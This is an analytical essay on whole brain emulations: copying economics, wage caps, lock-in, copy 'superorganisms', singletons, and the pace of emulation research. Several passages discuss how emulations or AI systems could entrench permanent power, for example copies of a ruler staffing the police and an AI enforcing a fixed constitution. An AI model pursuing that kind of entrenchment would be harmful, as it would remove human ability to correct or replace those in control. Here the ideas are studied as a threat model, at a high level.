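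The first people scanned may well also lose their lead. Hanson expects the earliest scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of younger people who can learn more. He also expects about 1,000 successful copy families, so one eccentric volunteer wouldn't set the character of the population. But if the first hundred people all came from one profession or country, their shared habits could persist even after most of them had lost their jobs to others.

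Early choices of location could be hard to reverse, like the width of railway tracks. Hanson estimates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. Firms would therefore want to be near customers and suppliers, and most emulations would live in a few big cities. A city that happened to have spare electricity, good cooling and helpful officials in the first few months might attract most of the population, who would then live under its laws. Another city with slightly better laws would have trouble attracting anyone unless many firms moved together.

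How much time people have to make these choices could depend on which part of the technology is finished last. An emulation requires a detailed scan, models of how each kind of brain cell behaves, and a computer that can run the models. Suppose the computers are ready last, the first emulation costs $1 billion a year to run, and that cost halves every two years. The cost would then take about 40 years to fall to $1,000 a year. In that time, people could scan thousands of candidates, see how the first few emulations got on, and argue about what the law should be.

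If computers are already cheap when engineers finish the scanner, the same $1 billion will run a million copies in the first year, perhaps all of one person. If the cell models come last, technicians may already have stored scans of many brains. There would be more people to choose from, but some might have died years earlier without saying whether they were willing to be copied. Computers are now closest to being ready and knowledge of how brain cells behave is well behind, so a sudden start looks more likely than a gradual one.

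Early laws could also be hard to change. Suppose the first court to hear a dispute over a copy's wages awards them to whoever paid for the scan. Investors then buy shares in copies, and banks lend against their future earnings. Even a fast human court might take six months to hear an appeal, long enough for the economy to grow several-hundred-fold. By then, reversing the decision would ruin much of the city. Societies can reverse even very bad property laws, but it may be expensive. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid the slave owners £20 million, roughly 40% of the government's annual spending.

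### Copies who would die for each other

A copy family with an early lead would keep it longer if other families couldn't imitate its advantages. Shulman thinks some families might have such an advantage because they are "superorganisms", his term for groups of related emulations who are each ready to end their lives for the group's shared aims.

The members could have different reasons. Some might agree with Parfit that little is lost as long as close copies continue. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if another copy could take up her plans each time.

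A superorganism could do every short task with temporary copies of its best worker, saved when she was most alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. It could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones who learned best and delete the rest. It could limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, as Ana might by stopping at 49,500 copies, and it wouldn't need a court to stop members from copying themselves. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage could let it price other workers out of the market.

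Superorganisms might also be dangerous in war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own people to retaliation. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies once it had built more computers, so it might regard the losses as no worse than a normal day's deletions.

Saved copies could make such a group's dominance last. After a short period of work, each of its police officers could be replaced with a fresh copy from the same file, so no officer would have time to develop doubts. The force could have one officer for every resident. Shulman notes that a force like this could protect a liberal democracy or a permanent tyranny. He suggests selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, since the winning group's character may depend on theirs.

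In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. Before an emulation is copied, it can agree that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware, and this takes much less than complete devotion to a family. He also sees drawbacks in shared values. Copies who do different jobs adapt to them differently, and it may be impossible to combine what they learn in one mind. A family that keeps going back to a single saved copy would therefore be slow to innovate, and its all-rounder would lose work to specialists.

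Hanson adds that in nature and in business, loyalty is usually stronger in small groups than in large ones. The parts of a body work toward common ends more than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees do so more than a nation's citizens. Even people who want the same thing can coordinate badly. He concedes that copies of one highly trained worker could cooperate a bit more easily, so organisations might become somewhat larger than today's, but he sees no reason to expect a worldwide one.

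Hanson seems right about ordinary work. Much of the gain in output that Shulman describes comes from short-term copies, and Hanson expects successful families to use those anyway. His reply is less convincing about police and soldiers. A prison guard who forgets everything she learned last month may still be good at her job, while an accountant who did the same would soon be useless. A government afraid of a coup might even prefer guards who never learn anything new. Contracts wouldn't replace them, since somebody has to enforce the contracts. So a superorganism could do only a small part of the economy's work and still decide who governs.

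### Could early choices last for good?

Hanson thinks people can usually make only minor adjustments to the future that competition brings. He also argues that values mostly follow conditions. If so, any values we try to give the first emulations will weaken once those values stop being useful.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that early events could have lasting effects. History has changed constantly so far, but it could still settle, as a roulette ball does. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors wanted other things, rivals invaded, or inventions upset their plans. MacAskill thinks technology could remove all these causes of change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a similar list and argues that advanced AI could keep an institution stable for a very long time.

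As MacAskill summarises their proposal, a dominant power could have an AI system enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and regularly restart the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted from it. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever judges disagreed about the US Constitution.

Emulations could do something similar. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. These copies might not have trusted each other, though. Hanson points out that identical values don't guarantee cooperation, and each copy might have wanted to be the one in charge. Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, which would take a few months at a thousand times human speed. A ruler could go back to a younger saved copy, but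 that copy would know nothing about the intervening centuries.

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This doesn't require anything to stay exactly the same. A war could lock in one country's influence, for example, even if that country's government later changed a great deal.

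A regime could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill suggests that one with a firm hold on power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in each stage, however long the stage lasts. After seven stages, or 1,270 years, the regime has about a 48% chance of having survived, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

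MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is a judgement, and others who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the idea. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in, the idea that early events could fix the long-run outcome, as one of the weakest parts of the argument. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

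Hanson and MacAskill disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of competition. If many cities and copy families keep competing, a city that sticks to founding principles that put it at a disadvantage will lose ground to one that drops them. A power with no rivals left can keep such principles for as long as it likes. MacAskill adds that competition could fade without a single winner if defending territory became much easier than taking it. Each group could then keep the territory it held at that point, even if it used that territory inefficiently.

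### Would it all have happened anyway?

Some people think that early choices make little difference because technology follows a fixed course. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for someone else to do it. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job.

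For people who think early events matter little, the best evidence is that inventors often come up with the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs. Civilisations with no contact have also made similar discoveries. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army, much as Spain did. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, also suggests, based on simultaneous inventions, that replaying history would produce much the same sequence.

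But a list of inventions that several people made leaves out those that nobody made. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two thousand years. People have also changed the order in which technologies arrived. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, and the United States put people on the Moon long before anyone could have made money from it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* adds that refrigerators run on electric motors instead of gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago.

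Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrain some technologies. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but they kept building nuclear weapons because nothing else was nearly as powerful. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years.

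Human cloning is the hardest case for them, since it has been possible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so a generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to test, because they can say that any technology people gave up wasn't decisive. This objection goes a little too far, since a country could prove them wrong by giving up a technology that had no substitute and would have brought a quick advantage. By their standard, emulations would be much harder to resist than clones, because an emulated accountant could start work the day it was made, while a cloned one would need twenty years to grow up.

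But even if someone was bound to build emulations, the emulations could still be different people living under different laws. If neither Bell nor Gray had lived, somebody else would probably have invented the telephone within a few years. Yet the patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. A temporary delay could also make a difference. Barnett and colleagues allow that people can delay a technology, and three more years before the first emulation went on sale might be enough to scan a thousand volunteers instead of ten.

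## What could be done to steer it, and at what cost?

Delaying the sale of the first emulation by a few years would help only if people used the time to change something. Governments could limit copying, influence which minds employers copy, or prepare everyone else for the transition. Some of these policies slow growth, and a country that adopts them when others don't may soon have little influence over what happens.

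### Limits on copying

The most direct remedy for low wages is a cap on the number of copies. If copying is free, Ana the accountant earns about $1,100 a year. If the government allowed only 49,500 accountants like her, each would earn $50,500. Copying may need different rules from human reproduction, which few governments limit. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms won't always be appropriate for digital minds.

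Hanson warns in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that higher wages would tempt people to keep hidden slaves. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman on serfdom. By 1300 western Europe was so crowded that free labourers earned little more than they needed to survive, and landowners had lost interest in owning them. In the sixteenth century, gunpowder opened the steppes to Russian settlers. Labour became scarce, and the ruling class tied peasants to the land so that they couldn't bargain for better pay. The owner of a hidden copy of Ana would make $49,500 a year under the cap, compared with $100 without it. Hanson thinks that finding hidden copies might require inspecting every object that could contain a computer, and that it would be safer to let wages fall.

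The temptation would be real, but it already exists in rich countries, where wages are far above subsistence and police and courts still keep slavery fairly rare. A firm that filed a million tax returns with only ten licensed accountants would also attract attention. The first emulations would be very hard to hide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that running one on today's hardware would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. But hiding them would get easier as computers improved, and an inspector can't always tell what an encrypted program is doing.

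In his 1994 essay, Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them. He argued that without a world government, a ban would only delay emulations until some other country made them, whereas a tax could compensate the people who lost out. In an email exchange with Hanson (2000), the cryptographer Hal Finney gave what looks like a stronger reason for a tax, which is that each new copy lowers the wages of other emulations. Hanson replied in *Re: Upload Economics* (2000) that anyone who makes a better product hurts competitors, but in a competitive market this does no net harm. He added that some way of sharing the gains would leave everyone better off, emulated or not. That is probably right, but someone would have to arrange the sharing. Hanson had also admitted that, if we count each copy as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Ana, with $100 a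 year to spare, would be helping to support humans who might own millions.

Another option is to require by law that anyone who creates a copy give it some savings. Hanson expects that without such a law, many copies would start life in debt, because a copy might still find its life worth living while it repaid a loan for its own computer. The endowment needed to pay a copy's computer rent forever could be small. If the economy doubled every three weeks and savings kept pace, capital would earn about 1,200% a year, so $83 would bring in $1,000 a year. But at that rate of return, a computer that rents for $1,000 a year would also cost roughly $83 to build, so the law would about double the cost of making a worker.

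A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote, one basic income and joint responsibility for crimes. If a government paid $10,000 a year to each of eight billion humans and each of 1,000 copy families, a family with a billion members would get a thousandth of a cent per member. So nobody would make copies to collect benefits, and copying wouldn't reduce what humans received.

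But the emulations would gain almost nothing, and each copy would depend on her family's goodwill. Families could govern themselves as they liked and end members they couldn't afford. Another participant asked when a copy who had changed a lot would be allowed to leave. One suggestion was a yearly quota of departures, tied to economic growth, with everyone else waiting in the family or in suspended animation. At a thousand times human speed, a month's wait would feel like 83 years, so most would presumably choose suspension.

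### A country that acts alone

Imagine two countries of equal size, Northland and Southland. Both economies would double every three weeks if people reinvested everything they earned. Northland taxes copying and gives the money to residents, who spend it. Southland has no such tax. If the tax takes 10% of what people would have reinvested, Northland's growth rate is 10% lower than Southland's.

| Share of returns that Northland taxes and spends | Northland's growth in two years | Northland's share of the two countries' output |
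|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 billion-fold | 50% |
| 1% | 21 billion-fold | 44% |
| 10% | 2.5 billion-fold | 8% |
| 50% | 165,000-fold | 0.0006% |

Energy would probably run short long before either country grew this much, but the table shows how quickly a small difference adds up. Northland could also afford to be generous to its humans. After six months, a 1% tax would raise nearly four times as much each year as the whole country produced at the start. The number of humans would hardly have changed, so the tax could make them all rich while Northland kept 44% of the output.

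Helping emulations costs far more, because their number grows with the economy. If Northland required an endowment for every copy, and the copies spent the income on free time, about half of all returns would go into leisure, as in the last row, and Northland would become insignificant. If investors could move their money to Southland, even a small tax might cost more than the table shows. The rule of one vote and one income per family is much easier for a country to adopt alone, because it only changes how that country divides votes and benefits.

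Falling behind needn't make anyone in Northland poorer, since even with a 50% tax its economy would be 165,000 times larger than at the start. The danger is that Southland could then take whatever it wanted.

### Changing which minds employers copy

Governments could also try to influence what the copies are like rather than how many there are. Bostrom suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* that taxes and subsidies could change which kinds of mind do well. A government could tax minds that hand over most of their thinking to rented modules, and subsidise minds whose lives include more than productive work.

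If Ana spends a tenth of her working time at the piano, her pay drops to $990 and she can't cover her $1,000 rent. If the government takes $50 from a rival who only works and gives it to Ana, she has $1,040 and the rival has $1,050, so both can cover their rent. If half of Northland's emulations worked a tenth less because of this subsidy, output would fall by about 5%. If growth slowed by the same proportion, Northland would have 23% of the two countries' output after two years.

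The government would also have to define what counts as a life with more in it than work. Employers would look for people who met that definition at the lowest cost, such as a tax lawyer who plays the piano but thinks about tax law while practising scales.

Steering is much cheaper when employers hardly care which mind they copy. If unhappy Cara costs them a dollar a year less than contented Ben, a tax of $2 a year on each copy of her would make them choose Ben. This would raise the cost of a worker by about 0.1%. If growth slowed by 0.1%, Northland would still have more than 49% of the output after two years. Finding out who is unhappy would be the hard part. Cara has a strong reason to hide it, because admitting it would mean fewer copies of her.

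### A single authority

Bostrom concludes that policies like these could hold in the long run only under a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. If protecting music, friendship and leisure uses any resources, places that don't protect them will grow faster and eventually be strong enough to set the terms for everyone else.

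This argument is convincing for expensive policies and long periods, but less so for a tax of $2 a year in an era that lasts two years. Governments could also try an agreement that covers only copying, though they would need a way to deal with a country that broke it.

Bostrom warns that a singleton could be oppressive and that the oppression could be permanent. Nobody could flee abroad or be rescued by a foreign army. People have little reason to take that risk if they expect competition to produce a trillion modestly happy workers, but much more if they expect it to end in an economy with no conscious minds.

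Enforcing limits on copying would require strong surveillance worldwide, which would intrude on people's privacy even under a decent government. Hanson describes a way to make this less intrusive. A short-term copy of a police officer could read through someone's private files, report only violations of the law, and then end, so that nobody would remember the rest. This would protect privacy if the laws were good and the officer was honest, but under a tyrant the officer would use the same access to report dissidents.

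### Hanson's more modest advice

Hanson recommends speeding up the modelling of brain cells, encouraging people to spread their assets, and mixing emulations' institutions with humans'. This advice is mostly about making the transition less sudden and keeping humans safe. The market failures he considers likely include emulations that run too fast, cities that aren't dense enough, and too much spending on negotiation. He doesn't mention low wages or long hours among them.

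For most people, the largest asset is their ability to earn wages, which emulations would make nearly worthless. Hanson suggested in 1994 that people should be able to sell part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. Suppose a 30-year-old nurse expects to earn $50,000 a year for 35 years. A tenth of that is worth about $100,000 today at an interest rate of 3.5%. If she sells that tenth and emulations take her job when she is 35, she keeps the shares, while the buyer has received only $25,000. This works only if she sells while buyers still think her wages are safe. Hanson also criticises tax laws that encourage people to put most of their savings into one house.

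He worries that people who could diversify won't bother, and will then demand that politicians fix their mistake. A government could avoid this by buying shares for everyone in advance, including people who have no savings. Any country could do this alone, because it changes who owns the capital and needn't reduce the amount of capital.

Mixing institutions could also start in one country. Hanson thinks emulations would be less likely to turn on humans they lived among, so he advises against confining them to space or the sea, or treating them as property. He also thinks especially heavy taxes on them would be unwise. This counts against the copying tax, although he still prefers that tax to a ban.

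### Are any options missing?

In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, the computer engineer Wei Dai lists six ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence. He was replying to Hanson's forecasts for the very long run, but the list is a useful check on the policies above.

| Dai's way out | How it might work with emulations | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| A singleton limits population | One authority limits copying everywhere | Yes, with the dangers Bostrom describes |
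| Strong security | Countries that limit copying can defend themselves | Yes, for those countries |
| Non-human capital | Countries with too many workers and too few machines fall behind | Only if other machines do most jobs better |
| Unlimited growth | Output grows without end | No, if copies multiply just as fast |
| Selfish memes | Ideas spread that make people spend money on things other than copies | Perhaps briefly, until people who resist them outnumber the rest |
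| Disease, war or disaster | Deaths keep the population down | Yes, but nobody would choose it |

Besides taxes and caps, a government could invest in strong security. If defence were much easier than attack, Northland could tax copying heavily and ignore its rival's size. A government that cared about emulations' lives might therefore do more for them by making computers hard to break into than by setting a minimum wage.

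Hanson objected that strong security would raise incomes only in the countries that limited their populations. If a billion emulations in one such country earned $50,000 and a trillion elsewhere earned $1,100, the world's median income would be $1,100. Dai replied that security could still work if some other pressure led most countries to limit their populations. He also questioned the focus on the median, since a rich minority could pay for things that everyone valued, such as preserving nature.

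The third way out suggests that a government could tax emulated labour but not other software. This would encourage the use of software with no feelings, and if that software did most of the work, nobody would need to make a trillion emulations to do it. The tax would slow growth only a little if the software was nearly as good as emulations. But it would prevent a great many lives that might have been worth living, so someone who holds the total view might oppose it.

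One reader compared limits on population to the way a body controls its cells. Cells could keep dividing until they ran out of food, but they receive signals to stop, and the immune system kills most of those that don't. The reader thought a society might control runaway breeding indefinitely if it could add new restrictions faster than people found ways around them. The comparison is only partly encouraging, since cancer causes about one in six human deaths.

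Dai's list is about income, so it leaves out policies that would improve life on a low income, such as the tax that favours Ben over Cara or a right to refuse deletion. Dai also warns that a list like this may omit something important because nobody has thought of it.

### Should research go faster or slower?

Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying emulations would make the transition more sudden. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so emulations would be cheap and fast when they arrived. The first few dozen people scanned might then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that developing emulations sooner is probably safer, because slower computers would make the change more gradual.

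Current costs give a rough idea of the difference. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour on today's hardware, or $350 million a year. Suppose the cost halves every two years.

| Year of the first emulation | Yearly cost at human speed |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $350 million |
| 2046 | $340,000 |
| 2066 | $330 |

If the first emulation arrived in 2046, an emulated accountant would cost over three times the $100,000 that a human accountant earns in our example, and the cost would take about 17 years to fall to $1,000. If it arrived in 2066, an emulated accountant would already cost less than $1,000, and employers could start making copies immediately. But the median neuroscientist expects human emulation in 2125, so research would have to speed up by many decades to make the transition gradual.

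Hanson's advice to speed up cell modelling follows the same reasoning. He thinks the transition would be most sudden and least expected if cell models were the last part of the technology to arrive. Eckersley and Sandberg partly disagree, because they see an advantage in the order Hanson likes least. They think, though less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people could then become emulations at the start. A larger first group would make it harder for one person's copies to take over.

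Some people want to hurry for a different reason. They think emulations might be safer than other kinds of advanced AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, points out that emulations would have human values and that we already know a lot about how humans behave. She doesn't expect emulations to remain the most advanced minds for long, since emulated researchers could design other AI faster than we can, but they might do so more carefully. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

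*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds this case weak. On current hardware, emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, so a four-year lead would give them at most about 20 years of work. An hour of their work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a human expert's. A slightly wrong emulation might also turn out "effectively drunk or insane", since even ordinary drugs can change people's moods and judgement a good deal. Better computers would weaken the objections about speed and cost, but the objection about timing is harder to answer. Human-level AI will probably arrive first, and even with its help, building an emulation would probably take at least a year. *Digital people could make AI safer* also gives emulations only a small chance of coming first, but suggests that the research could be useful sooner, through devices that connect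 brains to computers.

The research might even make matters worse by speeding up other AI. An emulation is as trustworthy as the original person only if its memory, emotions and ways of learning are all nearly right, but AI companies could benefit from partial results. If neuroscientists worked out the rule by which brain cells change during learning, a company could build it into its own systems decades before anyone ran a whole human mind. Engineers might also fill gaps in an unfinished emulation by training it until it performed well, which would make it more capable without making it more human. A half-finished project might therefore bring more powerful AI sooner without producing any emulations. Salamon similarly notes that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI too.

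The size of this effect is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, but it also estimates a tiny benefit. It gives a 1% chance that emulations are useful for safety and that the world pauses AI development long enough to build them. If so, it gives a 0.3% chance that the extra money would get them ready before the pause collapsed, and assumes that this would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

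If having AI a day earlier adds more risk than that, the money does more harm than good. This would be true if each year of delay cut the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. People who worry about AI enough to fund emulations for safety's sake probably think a year of delay would cut it by more. All these numbers are guesses, but they make a general push for emulation research hard to defend on safety grounds.

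Hanson most wants to speed up cell models, but models of how cells learn are probably the part of emulation research that AI companies could use most easily. Mapping which neurons connect to which seems less risky, but doing that first would leave cell models until last, contrary to his advice.

Publishing emulation research and its code involves a similar conflict. Eckersley and Sandberg think it would make emulation safer if people can keep their computers secure, but more dangerous if they can't, because thieves could then run emulations on stolen computers. They tentatively favour publishing. But companies that want to build other kinds of AI, rather than emulate people, could also read the research.
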